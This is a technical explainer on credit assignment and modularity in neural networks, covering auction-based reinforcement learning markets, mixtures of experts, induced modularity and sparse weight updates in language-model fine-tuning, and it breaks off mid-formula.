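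Samejima, Doya and Kawato note in *Inter-module credit assignment in modular reinforcement learning* that there is often a trade-off between letting modules learn their sub-tasks independently and making their combined behaviour optimal. For example, Remy's choice of filling may affect how Alfredo should wrap the burrito, and a system that learned the two tasks entirely separately might never discover this.

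### From the bucket brigade to the Vickrey auction

Separate functions can cooperate by trading with each other. Because a neural network's parameters are all coupled together, the blog post *Decentralized reinforcement learning* (Chang and Kaushik, 2020) compares today's networks to early computers, which were circuits built for single purposes. A market would let each part learn from its own profits and losses.

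The idea goes back to John Holland's bucket brigade algorithm of 1985. Simple agents bid for the right to act on the current state. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The winner then receives the bid of the agent that acts next, plus any reward from the environment. An agent therefore profits by producing states that later agents will pay for, and over many episodes the final reward passes back along the chain.

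Jürgen Schmidhuber added the requirement in 1987 that payments conserve credit, so that agents can't create money by trading. In 1989 he adapted the scheme to neural networks, using weight changes as payments. Eric Baum's Hayek machine (1996) removed agents that went broke and introduced new ones. Baum also observed that an agent's best bid should equal the Q-value of its action. But according to *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020), nobody had proved that such a market would optimise the whole system's reward.

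Part of the difficulty is that a winner who pays its own bid profits by bidding less than the action is worth. A Vickrey auction removes this incentive by charging the winner the second-highest bid. Suppose winning is worth 0.6 to an agent and the best rival bid is 0.5. Any bid above 0.5 wins and gives the agent a profit of 0.1, so bidding less than 0.6 can't increase the profit and might lose the auction. If the best rival bid is 0.7, the agent can win only by losing 0.1. No bid does better than 0.6 in either case.

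Chang and colleagues hold such an auction at every step. The winner's payoff is

payoff = reward + γ × highest bid in the next state − second-highest bid in this state

where γ is the discount factor. Agents that lose the auction get zero.

This rule alone doesn't conserve credit. Suppose the agent for action C bids 0.8 and the second-highest bid is 0.1. The agent can raise its bid to 5 and still pay only 0.1. But the agent that acted before it now receives 5 for reaching that state, which makes that earlier agent's action look far too valuable. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

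A lack of competition can also let the wrong agent win. Suppose winning is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, and they bid 100 and 0. The first agent wins and pays the other's bid of 0, so it makes a profit of 1. The second would have to pay 100 to win. Neither can do better by changing its own bid, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the less valuable action wins every time.

The cloned Vickrey society solves both problems by giving every action at least two bidders. Clones value a state equally, so when they bid truthfully, the two highest bids are the same and the winner pays exactly what it bid. Its payoff is then

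reward + γ × highest bid in the next state − its own bid

This is the error that Q-learning uses, with bids in place of Q-values. Chang and colleagues prove that it is a Nash equilibrium for every agent to bid its optimal Q-value. When all the agents do this, the highest bidder is always the right one to act. However, the proof doesn't guarantee that learning agents will find this equilibrium.

In practice, each bidder is a neural network that chooses its bids at random from a learned distribution, so two clones rarely make the same bid at the same time. This leaves a choice about which bids to use for the payments. Chang and colleagues tested these versions:

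| Version | Winner receives from the next auction | Winner pays |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | Highest bid | Highest bid |
| Vickrey | Highest bid | Second-highest bid |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | Second-highest bid | Second-highest bid |

The test was a corridor of six states with a reward of 0.8 at the right-hand end. The Vickrey version produced bubbles even with clones, and the agent for moving left bid more than the agent for moving right. The credit-conserving version learned fastest with clones, but without them its bids fell almost to zero. Each agent received only the second-highest bid in the next state, and the resulting loss grew with each step back from the reward.

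Chang and colleagues also tested the market on a navigation task, where it chose between pretrained skills for opening a door, reaching a green goal and reaching a blue goal. When they moved the reward from the green goal to the blue one, the market adapted faster than a PPO policy choosing between the same skills. Fewer of the market's weights changed, and they changed by smaller amounts. The researchers call this suggestive evidence that the market's weights were less closely coupled. But the market and the PPO policy also had different networks and objectives, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences from that of local credit.

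### Does modular credit help in practice?

The 2021 experiments tried to separate these causes. Chang and colleagues compared:

- PPO with one network for all the actions.
- PPO with a separate network for each action. The networks share no weights, but the softmax still links their credit signals.
- The cloned Vickrey society, with a separate network for each action and no softmax.

PPO also trained the bidders in the Vickrey society, using the same learning rates as the other methods, so the main difference was what each network was learning to maximise.

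The tasks were like walking through a series of rooms. The agent received the number of its room and the name of the one key in it, then chose from six actions, A to F, each for a different door. Choosing the door that matched the key moved the agent on, and any other action left it where it was. The agent received a reward only at the end.

In the linear chain task, the correct sequence was A, B, C. The researchers trained each agent for ten million steps, about twice as long as it needed, then changed one of the three decisions. In one new task, the last room contained the key for D instead of C. They did the same with two mixtures of two-step sequences. The sequences shared their first action in one mixture and their last action in the other. Three changes to each of the three arrangements made nine transfer tests, and the researchers ran every method ten times on each test.

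All the methods learned the original tasks at similar speeds, but the Vickrey society adapted fastest in all nine tests. The gap was largest when the last decision in the linear chain changed. In that test, PPO needed 13.9 times as many steps as the society, and PPO with separate networks needed 6.1 times as many.

Chang and colleagues explain this pattern by noting that after the change, PPO with separate networks became less likely to choose the earlier decisions, A and B, and had to relearn them even though they were still correct. Kaushik and colleagues point out that the Vickrey society's bids for A and B also changed but recovered much faster. This fits the chain example above, where one-step learning delayed the damage to A and B but did not prevent it.

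In another experiment, the agents learned task 1, then task 2, then task 1 again. The correct actions were A then C in task 1 and B then D in task 2, and the state showed which task the agent was in. The Vickrey society relearned task 1 more than ten times faster than PPO, even though the two had learned it at similar speeds the first time. The overall pattern was:

| Method | Separate networks | Independent credit signals | Learning task 2 | Returning to task 1 |
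|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | No | Slow | Slow |
| PPO with separate networks | Yes | No | Slow | Fast |
| Cloned Vickrey society | Yes | Yes | Fast | Fast |

PPO with separate networks returned to task 1 about as quickly as the Vickrey society, although PPO's softmax still linked its credit signals. So separate parameters seem to explain most of the advantage in returning to an old task, as Chang and colleagues also say. Independent credit signals may explain the advantage in learning a new one.

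Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the Vickrey society and PPO with separate networks also differed in how they explored, not only in their credit signals. A softmax policy that gives D a probability of 0.001 tries D about once in a thousand attempts, so it could be slow to discover the new answer even if A and B stayed intact. The Vickrey society explores through random variation in its bids, which might find D sooner.

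The experiments did not include two comparisons that would help. The first is one-step Q-learning with a separate network for each action, which has no auction but, according to the theory, should also adapt quickly. The second is one-step Q-learning with a shared network, which would show what independent credit signals can do without separate parameters.

The guarantee also doesn't cover much of what happened during the transfer tests. It requires a sequence in which no two steps lead to the same state. In these tasks, any wrong action leaves the agent in the same room with the same key, so an agent that enters the last room and tries the wrong door reaches the same state twice. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that unsuccessful sequences could contain cycles. Such sequences are common just after a task changes, when independence would be most useful.

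The size of the advantage may not carry over to other settings. The networks had two hidden layers of 20 units, and the tasks took at most three correct actions. The Vickrey society took twice as long to run for the same number of steps, so its largest advantage over PPO was about sevenfold when measured in computing time. The researchers used the same learning rate for every method, which may have suited some better than others.

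### Would short code make the constraint trivial?

A more basic problem with the theory is that a learning algorithm calculates its credit signals from x and f, using code that doesn't change during training. If that code is short, a short program can output any of the signals given x and f, so K(δ_t | x, f) stays below a fixed limit for every signal. The signals can't share more information than they contain, so their mutual information also stays below a fixed limit, which counts as zero.

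This applies to PPO as well as Q-learning. In the softmax example, a few lines of code can calculate the changes of −2/3, +1/3 and +1/3 from the probabilities and the return. Once we know those inputs, the changes share no information, just as the coin flips and their reverse share none once we know the original list. Even functions with shared weights would satisfy the equation for dynamic modularity after an update, because a short program could calculate all the new weights from the old ones and the record.

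Chang and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and their main text avoids it by assuming that the functions inside the credit calculation are not of constant length, so x and f don't make the credit signals easy to describe. But in their appendix they assume that these functions are of constant length, because they are operations such as addition and multiplication. The appendix's assumption describes real learning algorithms much better, and it makes the constraint trivial.

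The assumption in the main text has its own problem, because the theory also requires the functions inside the credit calculation to be independent of one another. A one-step method uses the same formula at every step, so if that formula contained a lot of information, all the credit signals would share it, and one-step methods would fail along with the others.

The result of the diagram test can also depend on how the program is written. PPO can calculate the softmax sum once and reuse it for every action, or recalculate it for each action. The credit signals are identical, but the diagram has a shared node only in the first case. Faithfulness is supposed to rule out such mismatches between the diagram and the information, but they are normal when the code is short.

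So the mathematics doesn't justify the classification of algorithms as it stands. But the classification still matches a real difference, which a simpler test can reveal without measuring information. The test is to change one reward in an episode, keep everything else the same, and see which functions get a different update. In one-step learning with a Q-table, only one entry does. In a softmax policy, every action's logit in that state does. With Monte Carlo returns, the values of all the earlier actions also get different updates, and with shared weights the change can reach any function that uses them.

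This test gives nearly the same results as the diagram. The main exception is that repeated states no longer matter for one-step learning, because each reward still enters only one credit signal. The test can also measure how much each function's update changes, while the modularity criterion gives only a yes or no. Chang and colleagues also call for a graded measure, and for a theory that is meaningful for actual programs of finite length.

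## Do separate modules form during ordinary training?

In experiments by Chang and colleagues, the agents that adapted fastest were designed with a separate network for each action. Most systems instead start as a single network in which almost any unit can affect any output. Training could in principle divide such a network into modules, but it usually does so only weakly. In experiments, the clearest modules appeared after researchers added a penalty, noise or a rule for choosing between parts.

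### Three ways to look for modules

Researchers look for modules in three ways:

- They check whether the connections form clusters, with strong weights inside each group of units and weak ones between groups.
- They check whether a group has a specialized function, for example whether it is active mainly for pictures of dogs.
- They remove or change one group, or keep it alone, and see which abilities survive.

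These tests examine a trained network, whereas algorithmic independence concerns what an update does. The tests can also disagree. For example, two tightly connected clusters may both help with every task, and a group that responds mainly to dogs may still be useless without the other groups.

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated networks as graphs and divided their units into groups with a standard clustering algorithm. They then calculated the normalized cut, which is the sum of the shares of each group's total connection strength that lead outside the group. If a tenth of the strength leaves each of two groups, the cut is 0.2. They found that trained networks were usually more clustered than newly initialized ones, and often more clustered than random networks with the same distribution of weights. So ordinary training produces some clustering,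 but this result doesn't show what the clusters do.

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) instead started from the functions and looked for the weights each one needed. They froze a trained network, gave every weight an on/off switch, and trained the switches to keep one sub-task working with as few weights as possible. They then compared the weights that different sub-tasks needed. Networks often used different weights for different functions, but they failed to reuse weights for the same function, so a network that had to add two separate pairs of numbers tended to learn addition twice. Both studies used networks far smaller than current language models.

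Specialized function can also appear before clustered connections. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, trained recurrent networks to remember two independent bits. They divided the units into two halves in advance and penalized the information that the halves' activities shared. On a scale from 0 to 1, the halves' specialization in different bits reached 0.62 with the penalty and 0.07 without it. The activities separated earlier in training than the weights did, which isn't very surprising because the penalty acted directly on the activities. The comparison without the penalty is more informative, because all 20 of those networks also learned the task, so the task didn't require modules.

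### Shared errors and competing experts

A mixture of experts is a network made of several smaller networks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each one contributes for a given input. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton, 1991) showed that whether the experts specialize depends heavily on the loss.

Suppose the target is 0, one expert outputs 1, the other outputs −2, and the gate gives each a weight of 0.5, so the blended output is −0.5. The obvious loss is half the squared error of this blend. Because the blend is too low, gradient descent raises both experts' outputs, which moves the first expert further from the target. Each expert learns to compensate for the other, so neither has to match the target on its own.

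A second option is to average the experts' separate squared errors. Both outputs then move towards the target, but the worse expert gets the bigger push because its error is larger. Jacobs and colleagues preferred a third loss, which makes the experts compete:

L = −ln Σ_i p_i · e^(−e_i²/2)

Here p_i is the gate's weight for expert i and e_i is its error. This treats each expert's output as the centre of a Gaussian curve and asks how probable the target is under the mixture. The gradient for an expert's output is its error times its share of the credit:

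share_i = p_i · e^(−e_i²/2) / Σ_j p_j · e^(−e_j²/2)

With equal gates, the two terms are proportional to e^(−0.5) = 0.607 and e^(−2) = 0.135, so the shares are 0.82 and 0.18. The three losses change the outputs as follows, with every number multiplied by the learning rate:

| Loss | First expert, now at 1 | Second expert, now at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the blend | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Average of separate errors | −0.5 | +1 |
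| Competitive | −0.82 | +0.36 |

The competitive loss also raises the gate's score for the first expert, in proportion to that expert's share of the credit minus its current weight (0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32). On another example, the second expert may be closer to the target and get most of the credit. Over many examples, each expert improves most on the inputs it already handles best, and the gate learns to send it those inputs.

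This specialization comes from the credit signal, since all three losses can train the same experts and gate. But the architecture supplies the boundaries between the experts. Jacobs and colleagues used the competitive loss to train mixtures of four or eight experts to tell four vowels apart in recordings of many speakers. The mixtures needed about half as many passes through the data as ordinary backpropagation networks, but the gate ended up using only two or three of the experts.

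### Routing collapse

Many current language models use sparse experts. In each expert layer, a small router scores the experts for every token and activates only the few with the highest scores, which saves computation. An unselected expert contributes nothing to the output, so it gets no gradient from the task, though momentum or weight decay can still move its weights a little. The silent hidden unit in the three-path network likewise got no credit, however useful it might have become.

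Routing can collapse when an expert that is slightly better at the start gets more tokens and therefore more training, which leads the router to send it even more tokens. If a layer has four experts of equal size and every token goes to the same one, three quarters of the layer's expert capacity goes unused.

The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss. The version in *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021), with a small weight in front, is

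balance loss = N · Σ_i f_i · P_i

where N is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, and P_i is the average probability that the router gives it. With four equally used experts the loss is 4 · 4 · (0.25 · 0.25) = 1. If every token goes to one expert with a probability of 1, it is 4. The fractions are counts and have no useful gradient, so the loss works by lowering the router's probabilities for overused experts. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes another method, which mostly avoids such a loss. It adds an adjustable number to each expert's score when the router makes its choice, and lowers that number when the expert is overloaded.

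Balancing the load across experts doesn't guarantee that they specialize, since assigning tokens at random would also balance it. The evidence from language models is mixed. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) found no obvious division by topic in a model with eight experts per layer, although some kinds of token, such as indentation in code, often went to the same expert. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) found much clearer specialization by subject and vocabulary in a model with 64 experts per layer. Both papers looked at which tokens went to which experts. Even if one expert processes many of the tokens about chemistry, other parts of the model may also store information about chemistry.

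### Competition inside an ordinary layer

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, produced similar competition without a separate router. They divided a layer of an image classifier into modules and, for each image, kept only the most active one. They also added two terms to the loss, neither of which used the images' labels, to encourage a clear choice for each image and even use of the modules across images.

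The classifier learned to recognize 100 kinds of object from ImageNet photographs. It had three fully connected layers of 512 units after its convolutional layers. With four modules in the second of these layers, its accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for ordinary training. Specialization, measured by how much information the selected module gave about the image's class, rose from 0.04 to 0.65. This measure is zero if the module and class are unrelated, and can't exceed 1.39 with four modules. Related classes, such as different kinds of dog, shared a module about three times as often as they would by chance.

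In the same network, a learned router with the standard balancing losses did about as well with four modules, reaching 57.6% accuracy and 0.50 on the information measure. With 16 modules, its accuracy fell to 51.0%, while the version without a router still reached 56.8%.

The removal test gave a less impressive result. For each class, Rossigneux and Haroun removed the module it used most, then compared how much accuracy fell on that module's own classes with how much it fell on all others. They also included a network trained with a penalty that concentrates weights within preset groups. The table shows the results for the second layer. The last two columns, in percentage points, come from a test with modules in both the second and third layers.

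| Training | Accuracy | Information about class | Loss on own classes | Loss on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.04 | 32.2 | 21.6 |
| Clustered weights | 57.7% | 0.05 | 37.4 | 15.5 |
| Sparse competition | 57.8% | 0.65 | 22.4 | 11.4 |

Sparse competition made the modules far more specialized by the information measure. But the difference between the last two columns was 11.0 points, barely more than the 10.6 points for arbitrary blocks of an ordinary network. Sparse competition looks somewhat better when the two columns are compared as a ratio, at 2.0 against 1.5, and its difference in the third layer was clearly larger, at 18.2 points against 6.8. Clustering the weights had almost no effect on the information measure, yet it gave the largest difference in the second layer. That difference is harder to interpret because a few of the clustered modules were responsible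 for most of the classes.

The 11.4 points lost on other classes also show that the modules were far from cleanly divided by class. Only one module per layer is active for each image, so removing a module can only affect images that would have used it. Many images from other classes must have used it too.

Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a version with the same added terms but left all the modules active. Its modules still became associated with particular classes, so the penalty was enough to produce specialization. But they didn't work reliably alone when the researchers switched the others off at test time. Modules worked alone only if the classifier also trained with one module at a time, which sends the task gradient only to that module. The experiment can't show how much of this comes from the gradient, because switching off the other modules also changes the output.

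### The race between pathways

Without such a rule, gradient descent tends to favour shared parts. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analyses this in gated deep linear networks, which are made of pathways with several layers of linear weights. Gates fixed in advance switch each pathway on or off for each example. (Unlike DeepMind's gated linear networks, these networks learn from a single loss on the output.) Each pathway gets credit only from the examples in which it is on, and its weights multiply one another's credit, as in the deep linear networks described earlier.

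Suppose two tasks occur equally often and both require an output of 1 for an input of 1. One pathway is on in both tasks, and each task also has a private pathway. Every pathway has two weights, a and b, which start at 0.1. If e is the remaining error, then

shared pathway: rate of change of a = b · e

private pathway: rate of change of a = b · e / 2

and likewise for b. The private pathway learns from only half of the examples, which explains the factor of one half. When the error reaches zero, the shared pathway contributes 0.905 to the output and the private one 0.095. With a single weight in each pathway, starting at zero, the split would have been only 0.67 to 0.33. Depth makes the race more unequal because a pathway that gets ahead also learns faster. If the weights start at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the shared pathway supplies 99% of the output.

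The outcome is different if the two tasks need different answers to the same input. If one task requires 1 and the other −1, their credit signals for the shared pathway nearly cancel, so the private pathways learn to remove the error instead. Training can therefore separate conflicting functions, even though it merges functions that agree.

This bias comes from the gradient, with no added penalty, although the architecture determines which pathways exist. As in the family-tree network, sharing helps learning transfer between tasks, but it also lets a later change to one task affect the other. *Make Haste Slowly* extends the theory to ReLU networks and finds that they tend to learn structured features that several contexts can reuse, rather than strictly separate modules.

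### Changing goals and connection costs

Modules also appear in networks trained by evolution instead of gradient descent. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved simple logic circuits and small neural networks by copying the better ones with random changes. One circuit had to calculate whether X and Y differed and whether Z and W differed, then combine the two results. When the goal stayed the same, evolution usually found circuits that mixed the two comparisons. When the goal switched every 20 generations between combining the results with "and" and with "or", the comparisons became separate modules. Evolution could then adapt to a switch by changing a few connections.

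Switching between goals produced modules only when the goals shared sub-problems. This limits how far the result applies, because many tasks don't keep the same sub-problems when they change.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found that modules could evolve with a fixed goal if connections had a cost. Their networks looked at eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and had to decide whether both sides contained certain patterns. The researchers measured modularity with a score called Q:

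Q = share of connections inside modules − share expected by chance

A network made of two completely separate modules of equal size has a Q of 0.5, because all of its connections are inside modules and half would be expected there by chance. After 25,000 generations, networks selected only for performance had a median Q of 0.18. Networks also selected for having few, short connections reached 0.42 and performed at least as well.

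In both studies, selection was based on each network's overall results, so the credit was about as unspecific as a broadcast reward. The modules came from the changing goals and the connection cost.

A connection cost can also produce modules in networks trained with gradients. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, gave each unit a position in a plane and penalized longer connections more. During training, they also periodically swapped the positions of units when this reduced the penalty. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 units and learned with PPO to move around small grids. They developed separate modules for different directions of movement. Neither the distance penalty nor the swapping alone produced modules as clear.

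The drop in performance depended on the task. On a task about reaching the right key, the success rate when modules first appeared was 0.8% lower than without the penalty. On two tasks with moving obstacles, it was 11.4% and 12.5% lower. The networks also had at least about 90% fewer parameters.

Soligo and colleagues then disabled individual modules. In a key network with a strong penalty, disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 95%. With a penalty near the level where modules first appeared, disabling the corresponding module reduced those moves by 91%, but disabling the other module reduced left and right moves by only 42%. So the network with the small loss of 0.8% had modules that were only partly separate. These results come from single example networks, but the test is strong because it changes a module and measures what the agent does.

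### Noise that grows with activity

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, found that the right kind of noise can separate a network's connections. Their network had three hidden layers of 32 units and learned four unrelated functions, each with its own input and output. They added random noise to the activity h of every hidden unit:

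variance of the noise = σ² · |h|^α

With α = 0, the noise is the same for every unit. With α = 1, its variance grows in proportion to activity, roughly as in many real neurons (Poisson noise). With α = 2, the typical size of the noise is a fixed percentage of the activity (multiplicative noise). After training, the connections formed four clear clusters with α = 1 or α = 2, but not with α = 0 or without noise.

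When noise grows with activity, mixing two signals can make the smaller one noisier. Suppose a network has to pass on the numbers 1 and 10. It could use one unit for each number, or two units that hold their sum, 11, and their difference, −9. Half of 11 plus half of −9 gives back the 1. If the noise in each unit is 10% of its activity, the 1 has noise of 0.1 when it has its own unit, but about 0.71 when it is recovered from the mixed units, which is as much as the recovered 10 has.

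But mixing also reduces the noise in the 10, from 1 to 0.71, so the total squared noise is the same either way. This fits the finding that a linear network didn't form modules even with multiplicative noise. With nonlinear functions, a mixed unit's response to an irrelevant input has to be canceled by the responses of other units, and noise makes the cancellation inexact, a problem that separate units avoid.

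Qian and colleagues got the same effect without any noise by adding a penalty to the loss:

penalty = sum over connections of (weight² × activity of the sending unit²)

For noise that doesn't depend on activity, the corresponding penalty is the sum of the squared weights, the standard L2 penalty. Rotating the network's signals mixes them without changing this penalty, so the penalty doesn't favor keeping them separate. L2 produced no modules in the experiment either. Backpropagation assigned credit in all of these networks, so the difference between them comes from the noise or the penalty.

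The penalized networks still mixed inputs when the task required it. When the researchers rotated two of the inputs before applying the functions, the network mixed those two in its first layer and kept everything separate in later layers. When the task mixed the outputs instead, the network mixed them only in its last layer.

Stronger noise produced clearer modules but larger errors on test data. The number of training examples needed for modules to form also grew exponentially with the number of functions. This is because the network needs examples that lie close together in every dimension to learn that an output doesn't depend on an input. If one function needs about 10 examples, four functions would need about 4 · 10⁴ = 40,000 by the paper's formula.

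Building the modules in from the start is much cheaper when the designer knows the structure of the task. Qian and colleagues trained networks on two opposite quarters of a bell-shaped surface. Networks with a separate block for each input usually got the other two quarters right, while fully connected networks didn't. (In about two or three runs out of 20, the modular network found a different surface that also fitted the training data.)

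### Sparsity and weak credit

An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, can also separate functions. It pushes every weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight is, so a weight stays nonzero only if its credit from the task is strong enough to offset the penalty. An L2 penalty pushes less as a weight shrinks, which allows many small weights to remain.

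In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 units on five calculations with pairs of seven-bit numbers: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). They set each weight to zero in turn, or estimated the effect of doing so, and recorded how much each of the five outputs changed. A weight scores 0 if it matters equally to all five calculations and 1 if it matters to only one. If 80% of its importance is for one calculation and 20% for another, it scores 0.6. A layer's score counts important weights more heavily.

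The median score in the deepest hidden layer was 0.28 over 30 runs without a penalty, and 0.88 with a strong L1 penalty. The first layer changed much less, probably because all five rules could use the same early features.

The researchers then kept only the weights that mattered most for one rule and set the rest to zero. The remaining network kept most of its accuracy on that rule and lost accuracy on the others. In another test, they ran the part of the network for a + b, then passed its result and a to the part for multiplication. Without further training, the two parts together kept much of the full network's accuracy on a(a + b), measured as the share of correct output bits. With a strong L1 penalty, they did at least as well as the full network.

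But keeping a part alone shows only that its weights are enough for a function. To count as a module, the part must also be removable or changeable without harming the other rules, which this doesn't test. The accuracies are also relative to the full network with the same penalty, so they don't show how much the penalty lowers accuracy.

Changing the credit signal had less predictable effects than changing the penalty. Shi and colleagues kept the L1 penalty but gave one rule five times as much weight in the loss, and the result depended on which rule they chose. Emphasizing ab or a(a + b) improved all five rules, and the parts for different rules stayed fairly distinct. Emphasizing a² or b² improved that rule but made the others worse on average, and the parts were much less distinct. Emphasizing a + b worsened performance even on a + b itself.

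The results also depend on the measure used. In a small linear network, Qian and colleagues found that an L1 penalty made the connections sparse without grouping them into modules. In their deeper network, so many connections disappeared that their method for counting clusters became unreliable. With the same kind of penalty, Shi and colleagues looked at what each weight did and found strong specialization.

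## Which weights does reinforcement learning change in a language model?

Reinforcement learning can appear to change only a small part of a language model, even without a penalty that favours sparse changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after a stage of training. Reinforcement learning and preference tuning, such as DPO, left 68.5% to 96% of the stored weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning on example answers left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

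Rounding can explain much of this pattern. Computers usually store these weights with only two or three significant digits, and reinforcement learning often changes them by too little to show. The pattern alone is therefore not good evidence that reinforcement learning changes only the part of the model that matters.

### The changed subnetwork

Update sparsity is the fraction of stored weights whose values are the same before and after training. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. They also tried smaller tolerances, which made a large difference for some models:

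| Model and training method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B, DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Mistral 7B, PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus 7B, KTO (a preference-tuning method) | 96.0% | 71.8% |

The changes were spread across the model's layers, with a similar share of weights changing in nearly every weight matrix. The layer normalization weights hardly changed. The changes were also nearly full rank, at 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum, so they covered almost as many independent directions as the matrices allow. A change can be both sparse and full rank. For example, a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has only 0.1% nonzero entries, but its rank is 1,000.

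To test whether training only the weights that change would be enough, Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model and noted which weights had changed. They then trained the original model again, setting the gradients of all the other weights to zero at every step. With DPO, average test accuracy was 41.9%, compared with 40.3% for full training. With PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps, accuracy on competition mathematics was 72.2%, compared with 69.8% for full training.

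They also report that the retrained models were almost identical to the fully trained ones, with 94.0% of the weights matching within 0.00001 for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. But these percentages include the frozen weights, which were bound to match. If the researchers froze about four-fifths of the weights, as the figures for the published DPO model suggest, the 6% that didn't match for DPO were about 30% of the weights that could change.

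All the weights matched within 0.0001, but this is a weak test. At the learning rate in these experiments, 0.0000005, a weight needs about 200 steps in the same direction to move that far, so many weights in the original model would probably pass too.

The changed weights also overlapped between runs. When two DPO runs differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, 59% of the weights that changed in a DPO run also changed in a PRIME run, compared with 23% expected by chance. So the original model influences which stored values change, regardless of what it is trained to do.

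### What bfloat16 hides

Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. The gaps between the numbers it can represent grow with the size of the numbers, from about 0.00006 near 0.01 to about 0.008 just above 1.

A fixed tolerance doesn't suit bfloat16. If a weight doubled from 0.000001 to 0.000002, Mukherjee and colleagues would have counted it as unchanged, although the format has more than a hundred values in between. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2025) scaled the tolerance to the size of the weight, so that a weight counted as unchanged only if its stored value was identical. By this measure, 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The models studied were mostly newer, which may explain some of the difference from the earlier range.

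Zhu and colleagues also report that most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, but they give no figures. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain why the learning rate matters so much. They trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics with GRPO. At each step, about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. Unchanged bfloat16 values therefore can't establish Mukherjee and colleagues' conclusion that about 70% of the weights in their PRIME run were never updated.

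Training programs usually keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights and round it to bfloat16 whenever they run the model. Miahi and Belilovsky use a rule of thumb for how far a weight w has to move before its rounded value changes:

needed change ≈ |w| / 256

A weight of 0.01 therefore has to move by about 0.00004. Their learning rate was 0.000003, and Adam moves a weight by about the learning rate when its gradient is consistent. The stored value would then change after about 13 steps in the same direction. If the direction were random at each step, the typical distance would grow only with the square root of the number of steps, and the change would take about 170. (The rule is approximate. A weight that starts exactly on a bfloat16 value near 0.01 has to move by about 0.00003, which takes about 10 steps in the same direction.)

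At this learning rate, one step is likely to change a weight's stored value only if the weight is smaller than about 0.0008. Between 95% and 98% of the weights in the five models were larger than that.

The 32-bit copy lets small changes add up over many steps. If a program updates bfloat16 weights directly instead, it loses any change too small to alter the rounded value. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that training this way needs a higher learning rate to compensate.

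Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured the effect of precision directly. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and compared its weights before and after each update that they sent to the copies generating answers:

| Number format | Weights that changed |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.5% |
| FP16 (16-bit, with finer steps than bfloat16) | 2.4% |
| bfloat16 | 0.6% |
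| FP8 (8-bit) | 0.07% |

Miahi and Belilovsky also cite *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which reports that training entirely in 32-bit precision eliminates the sparsity.

Many stored values are still unchanged after an entire training run because updates tend to change the same weights repeatedly. If each update changed a random 1% of the weights, only about 2% would never have changed after 400 updates. By the tenth update that Hu and colleagues tracked, typically 72% to 77% of the changed weights had also changed in an earlier one, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Rounding is one likely reason for this overlap, because small weights can cross a rounding boundary repeatedly while large weights rarely reach one.

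### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues don't think rounding is the whole explanation. They argue that reinforcement learning has a persistent bias towards certain regions of the pretrained model, which rounding makes visible. Their theory has three parts, which they call gates:

- The KL anchor keeps each update small. KL divergence measures how much the output probabilities of two models differ. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of outputs that the model already produces, so one step causes little divergence.
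- The model's geometry determines where the update goes. A trained weight matrix amplifies its input much more in some directions, its principal directions, than in others. The theory holds that updates avoid these directions because changing them would affect the model's behaviour too much.
- Limited precision hides the smallest changes, so the weights that change little appear not to change at all.

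For the KL anchor, they prove that if an update causes a divergence of at most K, then approximately

length of the weight change ≤ √(2K/μ)

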